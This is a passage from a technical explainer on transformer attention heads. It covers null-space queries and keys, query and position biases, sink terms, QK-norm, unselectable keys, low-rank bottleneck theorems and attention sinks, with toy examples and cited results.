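The derivation assumes that a score is only the dot product of $W_Q x$ with a key and that the softmax denominator sums only the visible tokens' terms. Many models change one or the other. The table applies four common changes to the toy text. In the last two rows, D's first slot is 0.01 instead of 0, so its query is $(0.01, 0)$, which is close to zero but not exactly zero.

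| Head | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, null query | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1 |
| Query bias of (1, 0) | 0.578 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 1 |
| Penalty of 0.5 per token of distance | 0.102 | 0.167 | 0.276 | 0.455 | 1 |
| Sink term with $b = 1$ | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.595 |
| Plain, nearly null query | 0.253 | 0.249 | 0.249 | 0.249 | 1 |
| QK-norm, nearly null query | 0.574 | 0.142 | 0.142 | 0.143 | 1 |

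GPT-2 adds a learned bias $b_Q$ to each query, so when $W_Q x$ is zero, the scores are $b_Q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{r}$. These scores depend only on the keys, so every $x$ in the null space ranks the tokens in the same way. *Multi-Head Attention* (2020) describes this term as attention "solely based on key content". The shift in LayerNorm has the same effect. Attention can still be uniform, but $x$ must now satisfy $W_Q x = -b_Q$, which cancels the bias, instead of lying in the null space.

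Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, measured the effect of the query bias in GPT-2 small. Across 300 texts of 40 tokens, an average of 56% of the attention from tokens in the second half went to the first token, for heads in the middle and later layers. Setting all query biases to zero reduced this to 25%. The bias therefore clearly pulls attention towards the first token, but removing it did not make attention uniform, which would have put about 3.4% on that token. A null query in these layers should therefore produce attention concentrated on the first token, a pattern known as an attention sink.

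The bias doesn't dominate every comparison. *Copy Suppression* (2023) ranked vocabulary tokens by the scores that one head in GPT-2 small gave them, and found that including the query and key biases barely changed the ranks. That test compared tokens by their content, so it would have missed a preference for the first position.

Namazifar and colleagues found that setting the query biases in RoBERTa-large to random values between −5 and 5 did far more damage than doing the same to the key biases. With random query biases, accuracy on SST-2, a test of whether a film review is positive, fell from 96.4% to 70.1%. This result shows that the model is sensitive to large random changes in the query bias, but it doesn't show what the trained values contribute.

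According to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), Alibaba's first Qwen models added biases to queries, keys and values to help with texts longer than those in training. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, compared model code in the Hugging Face transformers library and found that Qwen2 has these biases and Llama does not. According to its report, Qwen3 removed them. RoPE rotates the query bias too, so the default attention pattern depends on distance as well as on the keys. Ran-Milo and colleagues suggest that a model without query biases could build a substitute by having $W_Q$ read a feature that is constant across tokens. The null-space result would still hold in that case, but no token's vector would lie in the null space.

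**Additive position biases.** Some models add a bias to each attention score based on the positions of the two tokens. For a null query, the attention weights are the softmax of these biases alone. ALiBi, a method for language models, subtracts a penalty proportional to distance, so a null query attends mostly to recent tokens. *FlashBias* (2025) notes that the image model Swin Transformer and the protein model AlphaFold also use additive biases. With RoPE, a null query still attends uniformly.

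An added bias can also depend on the attended token's content. Herr, Spadaro and Tartaglione (2026), in *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers*, gave each token in an image model a learned score that is the same for all queries. After fine-tuning, this score approximated the token's average query-key score, more closely in deeper layers. For a null query in such a head, attention depends only on the learned scores.

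**Sink terms.** A head with a learned sink term adds $e^b$ to the denominator of the softmax, where $b$ is a trained number. For a null query this gives

$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{i + e^b}$$

The weights stay equal but sum to less than one. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that the sink term is equivalent to multiplying the ordinary softmax by a gate between 0 and 1. For a null query with $i$ visible tokens, the gate equals $i/(i + e^b)$. With $b = 3$, it is 0.33 when 10 tokens are visible and 0.98 when 1,000 are. A null query therefore shrinks the head's output in a short text but hardly at all in a long one. Bringing the output near zero in a long text requires strongly negative scores, and therefore a query with a large norm. In a layer with a sliding window, $i$ cannot exceed the window's size, so the gate stops increasing once the window is full.

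According to *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026), this design grew out of Miller's 2023 proposal to add a fixed constant to the denominator, which OpenAI made learnable in its open-weight gpt-oss models. Xiaomi adopted that version for MiMo-V2-Flash, and the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) credits it with letting a model that mostly uses sliding windows match or beat one that uses full attention throughout. *DeepSeek-V4* also lists learned sink terms.

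**QK-norm.** Query and key vectors can grow during training until the scores become so large that training is unstable. QK-norm prevents this by rescaling both before the dot product. The usual version applies RMSNorm to the query,

$$\hat q = g \odot \frac{q}{\sqrt{\lVert q \rVert^2 / r + \epsilon}}$$

where $g$ holds learned gains. An exactly zero query stays zero. A small one does not stay small. With $r = 64$, $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ and gains of 1, the query of length 0.1 from the earlier example grows to a length of 7.97, and the limit on its spread rises from 0.2 to about 16. To guarantee attention as even as before, the raw query would have to be no longer than 0.0001. A head with QK-norm thus gets almost no use from a query being nearly null.

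That calculation applies to normalising each head's query separately, as Qwen3 does. If a model normalised the queries of all heads in a layer together, a query much smaller than those of the other heads would stay small.

Tao and colleagues report that Qwen 3 and OLMo 3 use QK-norm, *ViT-5* (2026) adds Gemma 3 to the list, and Türkoğlu found it in the code of OLMo 2. *DeepSeek-V4* combines it with the sink terms. Versions that use LayerNorm instead of RMSNorm may include a learned offset, as in the formula in *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024). The offset remains when the query is zero, so it acts as a query bias.

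Tao and colleagues showed that QK-norm removes almost all information about length. In models with 190 million parameters, they swapped the lengths of keys between texts while keeping each key's direction. This raised the loss by 0.188 in the standard model and by 0.00012 in the one with QK-norm. They didn't swap query lengths, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the standard model depends on short queries. They also discuss QUEST, a design that normalises only the keys. Because it leaves queries unchanged, nearly null queries still attend almost uniformly.

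### The majority experiment

A query of full length can still attend uniformly to a long text if all keys have the same component along its direction. LayerNorm makes such a direction easy to learn because it subtracts the mean, which leaves every vector orthogonal to $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. If the merged query $W_K^T W_Q x$, with the unfolded $W_K$, is parallel to $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$, its dot product with every normalised vector is zero.

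Brody, Alon and Yahav tested whether a model learns this solution in training in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023). Their model received sequences of 50 tokens from 20 classes and had to output the most frequent class. It had one layer, one head, $d = 8$ and 584 parameters, with no causal mask, so each token could attend to the whole sequence. They trained it on 80,000 sequences, using ten random seeds with ordinary LayerNorm and ten with a version that skips the mean subtraction.

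With mean subtraction, the angle between the merged queries and $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ shrank during training until attention was nearly uniform. Without mean subtraction, the model also learned the task but needed about three times as many training steps.

The queries in this solution are nonzero. With one head, $r = d = 8$, and folding the mean subtraction into $W_K$ lowers its rank to at most 7. One direction in the head's eight-dimensional space is therefore orthogonal to every possible key, and queries can have any length along it. The residual vectors that produce these queries lie in the query-side null space of $W_{QK}$ but not in the null space of $W_Q$. In an ordinary head, with $r$ well below $d$, the folded key matrix normally keeps rank $r$. Such a head has a spare direction only if the unfolded $W_K$ uses one of its $r$ dimensions to read $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$.

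The threefold difference is in how fast the models learn. Setting $W_Q$ to zero would give exactly uniform attention with or without mean subtraction, so both versions could represent the solution from the start. Brody and colleagues caution that the effect appears mainly in small models, and they suspect that a model with a large $d$ finds other ways to compute a majority. In models with RMSNorm, a linear layer before the normalisation could subtract the mean instead.

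### Averaging and counting

Uniform attention suits any task in which every token counts equally. In the majority task, suppose each token's value marks its class: $(1, 0, 0)$ for a, $(0, 1, 0)$ for b and $(0, 0, 1)$ for c. For the sequence a, a, b, b, b, c, c, the average value is $(2/7, 3/7, 2/7)$, and a later layer only has to pick the largest entry.

The average gives the share of b's, not their count, so three b's in 7 tokens and thirty in 70 give the same average. Recovering the count also requires the length of the text, which uniform attention can supply too. If one value slot is 1 for the first token and 0 for all others, its average at position $i$ is $1/i$. Dividing the share of b's by this number gives the count. Precision limits the method in long texts, because one more b among 1,000 tokens changes the share by only 0.001.

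A null query produces this average at any length, whereas selective attention gets harder as texts grow. Veličković and colleagues trained a small model to find the largest of up to 16 items. When they tested it on more items, its attention became closer to uniform. They explain this by proving that each weight must shrink in proportion to $1/n$ if the spread of the scores stays below a fixed limit. The weights can shrink this way without becoming equal, so a head can still favour some tokens strongly over others.

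### Do trained language models use null queries?

Veličković and colleagues fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two of Google's Gemma models and measured the spread between the highest and lowest attention scores in every head. In Gemma 2B, the spread averaged 5.69 and was never below 2.28. Even at that minimum, the strongest token got almost ten times the weight of the weakest, so none of these heads was close to uniform. In Gemma 7B, the average was 5.82 but the smallest spread was 0.09, so in that head no token got more than about 9% more weight than any other.

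Nearly uniform attention therefore occurs in a trained language model, at least on this one file. The spread alone can't show that a null query caused it. Nearly identical keys would give the same flat pattern with a query of any length, and so would a query orthogonal to the directions in which the keys differ. Telling these causes apart also requires measuring the length of $W_Q x$ and the distances between the keys. For GPT-2, the evidence suggests that null queries are not a source of uniform attention, since its query biases favour the first token whenever the rest of the query is weak.

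## Keys in the null space, and attention patterns a low-rank head cannot produce

If an attended token's vector lies in the null space of $W_K$, its key is zero, and so is its score for every query. The softmax turns a score of zero into $e^0 = 1$, so the token still takes a share of the attention. If the other visible tokens have scores $s_1, \dots, s_m$, the null key's weight is

$$A_{\text{null}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_m}}$$

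If three other tokens each score 3, the null key receives $1/(1 + 3e^3)$, or 1.6% of the attention. If they each score −3, it receives 87%. A head therefore gives a null key little attention only if other keys score well above zero. To push the null key's weight below 1%, the exponentials of the other scores must sum to more than 99, which takes one token at a score of 4.6 or ten at 2.3.

Many null keys can also take most of the attention together, even though each scores 0. If 1,000 tokens have null keys and one other token has a score of 3, the null keys together get 98% of the attention. The other token needs a score of 6.9 to get half. A token ranks below the null keys only if its key has a negative dot product with the query, so its key must be nonzero.

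Biases change little here. A key bias cancels in the softmax unless the model uses RoPE, and a query bias changes the other tokens' scores but leaves the null key's score at zero. RoPE and QK-norm leave a zero key at zero. However, QK-norm scales a nearly null key up to full length, so that key can score as far from zero as any other. A sink term with $b = 0$ affects the other tokens' weights exactly as another null key would.

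### Tokens that share a key

If the normalised vectors of two tokens differ only by a vector in the null space of $W_K$, the two tokens have the same key. Position effects aside, they receive equal attention weight from every query.

In the toy head with $d = 4$ and $r = 2$, a vector's key is its first and third slots. The vectors $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, $(1, -1, 1, 1)$, $(1, 1, 1, -1)$ and $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ all have the key $(1, 1)$. No query can score one of them above the others, so none can get more than a quarter of the attention. Their values are their third and fourth slots, which average to $(1, 0)$, so the head loses whatever the fourth slot encoded.

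RoPE can break such a tie between tokens at different positions. GPT-2's position embeddings break it only if $W_K$ reads them.

The condition applies to vectors after normalisation. The residual vectors $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(1, 0, 1, 2)$ differ only in the fourth slot, which this head's key matrix maps to zero. RMSNorm divides the second vector by a larger number, so the keys are $(1.41, 1.41)$ and $(0.82, 0.82)$. For the query $(2, 0)$, the scores are 2 and 1.15, and the first token gets 2.3 times the weight of the second.

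### Keys that can never win

In a head with $r = 1$, queries and keys are single numbers. A positive query gives the highest score to the largest key, and a negative query gives it to the smallest. A key between these two is unselectable, meaning that no query gives it the highest score.

With more dimensions, the convex hull replaces the interval between the smallest and largest key. The convex hull of a set of keys contains all their weighted averages, with weights that are nonnegative and sum to one. In two dimensions, it is the region inside a rubber band stretched around the keys. Suppose a key $k_0$ is an average of other keys, $k_0 = \sum_j \lambda_j k_j$. Then

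$$q \cdot k_0 = \sum_j \lambda_j\,(q \cdot k_j) \le \max_j\, q \cdot k_j$$

An average can't exceed the largest number in it, so $k_0$ can at best tie for the highest score. Brody and colleagues take this result from Demeter, Kimmel and Downey, who proved it in 2020 for the words a language model can predict.

A null key scores zero for every query, so it receives more attention than any other key only when all the others score below zero. Some query makes this happen if zero lies outside the convex hull of the other keys. If zero lies inside the hull, no query does.

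An unselectable key can still receive much attention. Because its score is an average of other scores, its weight $A_0$ is the geometric average $\prod_j A_j^{\lambda_j}$ of their weights. The inequality between arithmetic and geometric means then gives

$$A_0 \le \frac{1}{1 + e^{H}}, \qquad H = -\sum_j \lambda_j \ln \lambda_j$$

A key midway between two others can get at most a third of the attention, and a key at the centre of $m$ others can get at most $1/(m+1)$. A key nine tenths of the way from one key to another can get at most 42%. The limit is never more than half, so the head can't give most of its attention to an unselectable key, but it may give the key a large share alongside its neighbours.

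### The scaling experiment and its gap

Brody and colleagues argued that LayerNorm prevents unselectable keys. Before applying the learned gains, LayerNorm scales every vector to length $\sqrt{d}$, so all vectors lie on a sphere and none is an average of the others. A query in a vector's own direction selects it, because every other vector on the sphere has a smaller component in that direction. Nonzero gains stretch the sphere but don't move any vector into the convex hull of the others.

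To test this, the researchers trained two four-layer language models with GPT-2's architecture and $d = 8$ on Wikipedia for 50,000 steps. One used ordinary LayerNorm and the other skipped the division by the standard deviation. They then counted the unselectable vectors at the input of each attention layer, using passages from a question-answering data set.

| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
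|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without scaling | 51.0% | 32.2% | 34.7% | 36.8% |
| With scaling | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the geometry and would also appear in an untrained model. The model without scaling had higher training and test losses, but removing the scaling also lets the inputs to attention vary in size, which could raise the loss for other reasons.

The keys in this experiment are the $d$-dimensional normalised vectors before the head multiplies them by $W_K$. To select any of these vectors, the merged query $W_K^T q$ would need to be able to point in any direction in the $d$-dimensional space. In a low-rank head, it always lies in the $r$-dimensional read subspace of $W_K$. Projecting the sphere of normalised vectors onto that subspace gives a solid ball, so vectors on the sphere can land in the ball's interior.

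Three tokens are enough to show this in the toy head. The vectors $(2, 0, 0, 0)$, $(-2, 0, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 2, 0, 0)$ have the same length, but their keys are $(2, 0)$, $(-2, 0)$ and $(0, 0)$. A merged query along $e_2$ would select the third token, but the head can't produce one because $W_K$ maps $e_2$ to zero. The third key lies midway between the other two, so no query can give it more than a third of the attention. LayerNorm's guarantee therefore doesn't extend to the keys inside a head with $r < d$.

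### How many keys are unselectable at real head sizes

A calculation with random keys suggests that unselectable keys are rare in heads of ordinary size. Suppose the $r$ components of every key are independent standard normal variables. A typical key then has length about $\sqrt{r}$. If the query points in that key's direction, another key scores higher only if its component along that direction, which is also standard normal, exceeds $\sqrt{r}$. The probability that any given other key does so is 2.3% at $r = 4$, 0.23% at $r = 8$ and less than $10^{-15}$ at $r = 64$. Even among a million random keys, a typical key in a head with $r = 64$ is almost certainly selectable.

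In the master's thesis *Stolen Attention in Transformers*, Williams (2024) looked for the effect in four trained models. Each had $d = 512$, twelve layers and 54.2 million parameters. They differed only in having 8, 32, 64 or 128 heads per layer, so $r$ was 64, 16, 8 or 4. Williams trained them on Wikipedia articles and then on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The algorithm for computing the hull was intractable above eight dimensions, so Williams could test only the two models with the smallest heads.

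At $r = 8$, at least 85% of the keys lay on the surface of the hull, where the head can select them, and for many questions all of them did. At $r = 4$, every question had some keys inside the hull, and longer questions had a larger share inside. The lowest share on the surface at $r = 8$ was higher than the highest at $r = 4$. The plots show one head from each model, which Williams found representative after inspecting the others.

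Tokens with keys on the surface tended to reach higher attention weights than tokens with keys inside. The limit on interior keys can't fully explain this, because the difference was larger at $r = 8$ than at $r = 4$ and persisted when Williams replaced the dot product with a measure that makes every distinct key selectable. Trained models may put the keys of important tokens far from the others.

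The replacement score was the negative squared distance between query and key:

$$-\lVert q - k_j \rVert^2 = 2\,q \cdot k_j - \lVert k_j \rVert^2 - \lVert q \rVert^2$$

The last term is the same for every key and cancels in the softmax. The rest is a dot product with a penalty for long keys. A query equal to a key has distance zero from it and a positive distance from every different key, so any key can get the highest score. In the model with $r = 8$, this change raised accuracy on OpenBookQA from 35.2% to 40.4% but didn't improve the loss in the first stage of training. The gain is 26 of the 500 validation questions, from a single pair of runs. Williams also suggests that distance may separate vectors better in so few dimensions.

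The thesis only extrapolates to larger heads. Because so many keys were already on the surface at $r = 8$, Williams doubts that the effect matters in large models, and Brody and colleagues expect the same for high dimensions. The questions averaged 62 tokens, which was also too short to test $r = 64$. Up to $r + 1$ keys in general position are all on the surface, so a head with $r = 64$ would normally have no interior keys with fewer than 66 tokens.

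Trained keys may differ from random ones by varying mainly along a few directions. Stretching or squeezing the key space doesn't move a key into or out of the hull, but it changes how far a key stands out. The largest score lead that a query can give key $k_j$ over its closest rival is

$$\frac{\lVert q \rVert \cdot \text{distance from } k_j \text{ to the hull of the other keys}}{\sqrt{r}}$$

With $r = 64$ and a query of length 8, a key's score lead over its closest rival is at most its distance from the hull. A key 0.1 outside the hull is selectable, but it can get at most 11% more weight than its closest rival, so in practice it gets little more weight than a key just inside the hull would.

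We can check whether a key $k_j$ is selectable without computing the entire hull, by looking for a query $q$ with $q \cdot (k_j - k_m) \ge 1$ for every other key $k_m$. This is a linear program with $r$ unknowns and one inequality per other key, which standard software solves easily at $r = 128$. In a model with RoPE, the test should use the rotated keys.

**Equal key lengths inside the head.** QK-norm rescales the keys after $W_K$, which puts them on a sphere in the head's own $r$ dimensions. With nonzero gains, every key is selectable unless it is zero or coincides with another. Keys that point in the same direction coincide after rescaling, even if their original lengths differed. In a head with $r = 1$, for example, all positive keys become equal, and the head can no longer attend most to the largest.

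A selectable key does not necessarily get most of the attention weight. Suppose $r = 64$, so scores are divided by $\sqrt{r} = 8$, and queries and keys all have length 8. A query aligned with one key gives it a score of 8, and a key at an angle $\theta$ to the query scores $8 \cos\theta$. At 30 degrees, the scores differ by only 1.07, so the aligned key gets 2.9 times the other key's weight. If all the other keys are at right angles to the query, the aligned key's share of the weight falls to half once there are about 2,980 of them.

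### The low-rank bottleneck theorem

Selecting one token is easier than producing a full table of attention weights. Bhojanapalli and colleagues proved that a head can produce any table of positive weights for a given text of $n$ tokens if $r = d \ge n$ and the tokens' vectors are linearly independent. Because the vectors are independent, we can choose $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to produce any $n$ by $n$ table of scores. If we set each score to the logarithm of the desired weight, the softmax returns the desired weights.

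They also proved that this fails for some texts and patterns when $r = d < n$. Their counterexample has $r = d = 1$ and two tokens, whose vectors are 1 and 0. The second token's query is zero, so its attention is uniform, and no choice of weights can produce a split of 75% to 25%.

A more general argument shows the role of rank. Without a causal mask,

$$\ln A_{ij} = s_{ij} - \ln \sum_m e^{s_{im}}$$

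The table of scores has rank at most $r$. The logarithm of each attention weight is its score minus a term that is constant within each row, and subtracting that term adds at most one to the rank. The logarithms of the attention weights therefore form a table of rank at most $r + 1$, whatever the head's weights and inputs are.

If each of $n$ tokens gives 99% of its attention to itself and spreads the rest evenly over the others, the logarithms of the attention weights form a matrix of rank $n$. Producing this pattern exactly therefore requires $r \ge n - 1$, so no head of ordinary size can do it for 1,000 tokens.

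A close approximation takes only two dimensions. If the keys of 100 tokens are spaced evenly around a circle and each token's query points at its own key, neighbouring keys are 3.6 degrees apart and every token scores highest with itself. The head differs from the exact pattern only in how it divides the small remainder of the attention, most of which goes to the neighbours. However, the scores must be large. For each token to give itself about 99% of its attention, its score with itself must be around 2,500.

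With more dimensions, a head can focus each token's attention on itself using smaller scores. With $r = 64$, random key directions and a top score of 8, each of 100 tokens places about 95% of its attention on itself. At a top score of 16, the share is over 99.9%, even with 1,000 tokens. The requirement $r \ge n - 1$ therefore comes from specifying the small weights exactly.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues recommend making $r$ as large as the length of the text. They point out that BERT-large trained mostly on texts of 128 tokens, so with $d = 1024$, $r$ was smaller than the text length once the model had more than eight heads. Its performance fell beyond eight heads, which fits the theorem but could have other causes.

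### Sparse patterns need few dimensions

In *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices*, Likhosherstov, Choromanski and Weller (2021) asked whether a head with fixed weights can produce any pattern in which each token attends to only a few others, if the input is chosen to suit the pattern. When the precision and the maximum number of large entries per row and column are fixed, the $r$ their construction needs grows only with the logarithm of the text length. The same holds with a causal mask.

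The proof starts with a table of scores that would give the desired pattern. A random projection then compresses the vectors whose dot products are those scores. This changes every dot product slightly, but rarely by enough to alter the pattern. The projected vectors become the queries and keys.

The bound's growth rate is more informative than its value. For 1,000 tokens that each attend to one other token, with every remaining weight below 1% of the largest, the formula gives about 12,500 dimensions. The theorem allows at most 2,000 at this text length, so it guarantees nothing in this case. The random-key calculation above shows that far fewer dimensions can be enough.

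The rank $r$ that a head needs depends more on how many tokens it must pick out at once than on the length of the text. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) studies a task in which each token lists $t$ positions and must receive the average of the data stored there. Up to factors that depend on numerical precision and the logarithm of the text length, one head can do this if and only if $r$ is at least of the order of $t$. The difficulty comes from averaging an arbitrary subset that differs from token to token, since a null query is enough to average all tokens.

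Sanford and colleagues also compared relations between two tokens with relations among three. In their tasks, each token holds a number. A single head can determine, for every token, whether its number and some other token's number sum to zero modulo a fixed number. A single layer cannot do the same for sums of three tokens unless the number of heads or their size grows as a power of the text length. The attention score compares only two tokens at a time. This limit applies to the total size of the layer, so it leaves open whether many small heads can replace one large head.

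### A task where more heads don't compensate

Amsel and colleagues studied a task for which they can't. The input is a set of vectors of length one and a further vector $y$, and the layer must return the vector nearest to $y$. For vectors of length one,

$$\lVert x - y \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\,x \cdot y$$

so the nearest vector is the one with the largest dot product. A single head with $r = d$ solves the task for any number of vectors if $W_{QK}$ is a large multiple of the identity matrix and $W_{OV}$ is the identity.

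In *Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers*, Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna prove a lower bound for low-rank heads using only two candidates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, drawn at random and at right angles to each other. The answer depends on the sign of $(x_1 - x_2) \cdot y$. A head can't detect the part of $x_1 - x_2$ in its key-side null space, but that part affects the answer as much as any other. In their slides, they summarise the bound informally as saying that the mean squared error is at least $\epsilon$ whenever the number of heads is below roughly $(d/r)^{1/\epsilon}$.

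The proof expands the correct answer in spherical harmonics, which generalise the sine and cosine waves of Fourier analysis to a sphere. The answer treats all directions alike, so it spreads evenly over the harmonics of each frequency. A head that depends on only $r$ directions of the candidates can match only a small share of these harmonics, so a limited number of heads leaves most of them unmatched. The unmatched harmonics make up the error.

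If the required error is below a constant divided by $d + 1$, the number of heads must exceed a constant times

$$2^{\,d - (r+1)\log_2(2d/r)}$$

For GPT-2 small's dimensions, $d = 768$ and $r = 64$, the exponent is about 470. At $r = d/2$, it is negative, so the bound is trivial. Amsel and colleagues covered this case with a variant that adds a fixed number to each candidate's squared distance. For that variant, the number of heads or the size of their output weights must grow exponentially in $d - r$, even if $r$ is 99% of $d$.

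The bound holds even if each head uses all of $y$, has a full-rank OV matrix and sets its attention with any function of the projected candidates. The limit therefore comes entirely from the key-side null space, and position biases, RoPE or a better query matrix wouldn't help.

Additional layers help, at least with two candidates. A random head with $r = 1$ picks the right candidate more than half the time, by a margin on the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$, and a second layer can take a majority vote over many such heads. This construction needs extra dimensions that label the candidates and on the order of $d^3/\epsilon^2$ heads. Amsel and colleagues conjecture that no low-rank transformer of fixed size, however deep, can handle an arbitrary number of candidates.

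They also trained standard transformers with $d = 64$ on 16 random vectors. Each token had to find the vector farthest from its own, because the nearest would be its own. With one layer, only heads with $r = 64$ learned the task accurately. Even 128 heads with $r = 32$ failed, despite having 64 times as many query and key parameters as a single full-rank head. The successful one-layer models learned a $W_{QK}$ close to a large negative multiple of the identity, as the theory suggests. Two-layer models with low-rank heads became less accurate as the number of vectors grew.

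The published version, *Quality over Quantity in Attention Layers*, concludes that under the usual rule of $d/r$ heads, adding heads lowers the rank and can severely reduce accuracy on some tasks. The proof uses random vectors, but in text some directions of the residual stream matter more for a given comparison than others. A large null space does no harm if the directions in it are irrelevant to the head's task. Amsel and colleagues leave the extension to data like text open.

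### How many relations a layer can store

Adler asks how many relations between particular tokens a layer's queries and keys can encode. His task, relational graph recognition, has $m$ items and $E$ directed relations between them. Given any selection of the items, the layer must find every related pair in it. He measures the layer's size by its total key dimension, $D_K = hr$.

If each item has its own dimension ($d = m$) and is related to one other item, a single small head is enough. Each item gets a key with $r$ random entries, each $+1$ or $-1$, and a query equal to the key of its target. A correct pair then has a dot product of $r$, while a wrong pair's is typically of order $\sqrt{r}$. An $r$ proportional to $\log m$ separates all correct pairs from all wrong ones, for the same reason that random projections work for sparse patterns.

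When $d$ is much smaller than $m$, the items' vectors overlap and the relations interfere. Adler proves that the layer then needs a total key dimension of at least the order of

$$\frac{E}{d}\,\log\frac{m^2}{E}$$

The bound holds because the query and key matrices have only $2dD_K$ entries in which to encode which of about $(m^2/E)^E$ possible sets of relations is correct. For one relation per item, the bound becomes $(m/d)\log m$, or $\log m$ when $d = m$. Adler's construction matches this order in a model that takes the highest score across heads, but needs one more logarithmic factor with softmax.

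### Why the limits differ

The theorems use the same kind of head but differ in what they hold fixed and how accurate the result must be.

| Work | Weights and inputs | Required result | Size needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhojanapalli and colleagues | Weights may be tailored to one given text | Every attention weight, exactly | $r$ about the length of the text |
| Likhosherstov and colleagues | Weights fixed, inputs tailored to the pattern | A few large weights per token, approximately | $r$ grows with the logarithm of the length |
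| Sanford and colleagues | One set of weights for all inputs, with any processing of each token beforehand | The average of any $t$ listed tokens | $r$ of the order of $t$ |
| Amsel and colleagues | One set of weights, inputs spread evenly over all directions | The nearer of two vectors, with small average error | $r$ close to $d$, or extremely many heads |
| Adler | One set of weights, given embeddings | All stored relations, in any selection of items | $hr$ of the order of $(E/d)\log(m^2/E)$ |

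The two results differ most in how freely the inputs can be chosen. Likhosherstov and colleagues can put everything that distinguishes the tokens into the few directions the head reads. In a trained model, earlier layers can do some of this, but the same residual vectors must also serve other heads, and the embeddings overlap. In the task of Amsel and colleagues, the relevant information is in all $d$ directions from the start, and a single-layer model has no earlier layer to move it into the few directions a head reads.

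A small $r$ therefore doesn't by itself prevent a head from attending sharply to one token in a long text, but the head can't compare tokens along directions in its key-side null space. The keys are known for a particular head and text, so the linear program can determine, without assumptions about typical inputs, which tokens some query could rank first.

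## Tokens that are attended to but contribute nothing

Softmax weights sum to one, so a head must always attend to something. A null query does not switch it off, because the head then adds the average OV output of its context. For the head to add nothing at position $i$, the weighted sum itself must vanish:

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j = 0$$

A head can produce almost no output by putting nearly all its attention on a token whose vector lies in or near the value-side null space. This is more reliable than having the contributions of different tokens cancel, which would require the attention weights to be balanced anew for each text.

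The toy head with $d = 4$ and $r = 2$ can attend to a token that contributes nothing to its output, because it uses the direction $e_1$ to compute keys but not values. In the text below, token S lies along $e_1$, and D is the current token, with query $(1, -1)$.

| Token | Residual vector | Value | Score from D | Attention weight | Weight times length of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 1.41 | 0.647 | 0 |
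| B | (0, 0, 2, 0) | (2, 0) | −1.41 | 0.038 | 0.076 |
| C | (0, 0, 0, 2) | (0, 2) | 0 | 0.157 | 0.315 |
| D | (1, −1, 1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.157 | 0.222 |

S gets the most attention but adds nothing to the output because its value is zero. The average value is $(0.234, 0.472)$. Without S, the same query would give $(0.663, 1.337)$, which has the same direction but is 2.8 times as long. In general, a token with weight $a$ and a zero value reduces every other token's weight by the same fraction, so it scales what the head would otherwise add by $1 - a$. If $W_Q$ were five times as large, S would get 99.8% of the attention and D would receive almost nothing from the head.

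### Resting positions

Elhage and colleagues observed this behaviour in small trained models, where some heads attend to certain tokens by default when no token matches the query. Their induction heads, for example, attend to the special token at the start of the text if the current token has not occurred before. The value vectors at such positions are small, so a plot of the raw weights exaggerates their role. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiplied each weight by the length of the attended token's value vector, a method they credit to Kobayashi and colleagues. The last column of the table shows this value-weighted pattern, in which S disappears and C ranks first.

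However, the length of a value depends on the basis used inside the head. Stretching the first value coordinate tenfold and adjusting $W_O$ to match leaves the model unchanged but raises B's entry from 0.076 to 0.76. Using the length of $W_{OV}\,x_j$ instead avoids this dependence. Neither length shows when the contributions of two tokens cancel.

GPT-2 adds a learned bias $b_V$ to every value, so a token in the null space of $W_V$ still contributes $W_O b_V$ scaled by its attention weight. Since the weights sum to one, the biases add $W_O b_V$ to the head's output whatever the head attends to.

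### Attention sinks and why they form

In large models, the resting position is usually the first token, which then acts as an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts how Xiao and colleagues found the effect while running language models on long streams of text with only the most recent keys and values in memory. As soon as the first few tokens fell out of the cache, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by orders of magnitude. Keeping four initial tokens restored it. The toy head shows how losing a token that adds nothing to the output can raise perplexity. The token's attention weight passes to all the others, so the head's output grows.

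Xiao and colleagues attributed sinks to the softmax. According to *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026), they argued that attention from a query without a strong match must still go somewhere, and that early tokens are convenient targets because every later token can attend to them.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves a version of this intuition for one task. Each text has a first token without content and one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far except the first, and everywhere else it must output zero. For a single softmax layer's worst-case error to approach zero, the layer must put nearly all its attention on the first token at every position except the trigger.

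The proof relies on the value-side null space. If the head gave substantial attention to ordinary tokens at a position where it must output zero, the OV matrix would have to map those tokens close to zero. The head then couldn't output their content at the trigger, where the task requires it. The first token has no content that the head needs to output, so the OV matrix can map it to zero without hurting performance on the task.

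For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proves only that some layer has a sink at some position. The result also covers any other attention rule whose weights sum to at least a fixed positive number, provided that adding a key never raises another key's weight. ReLU attention, which replaces the softmax with the positive part of each score, has no such minimum for the sum of its weights. It can solve the task without attending to the first token, and the ReLU models that Ran-Milo trained developed no sinks, while the softmax models did.

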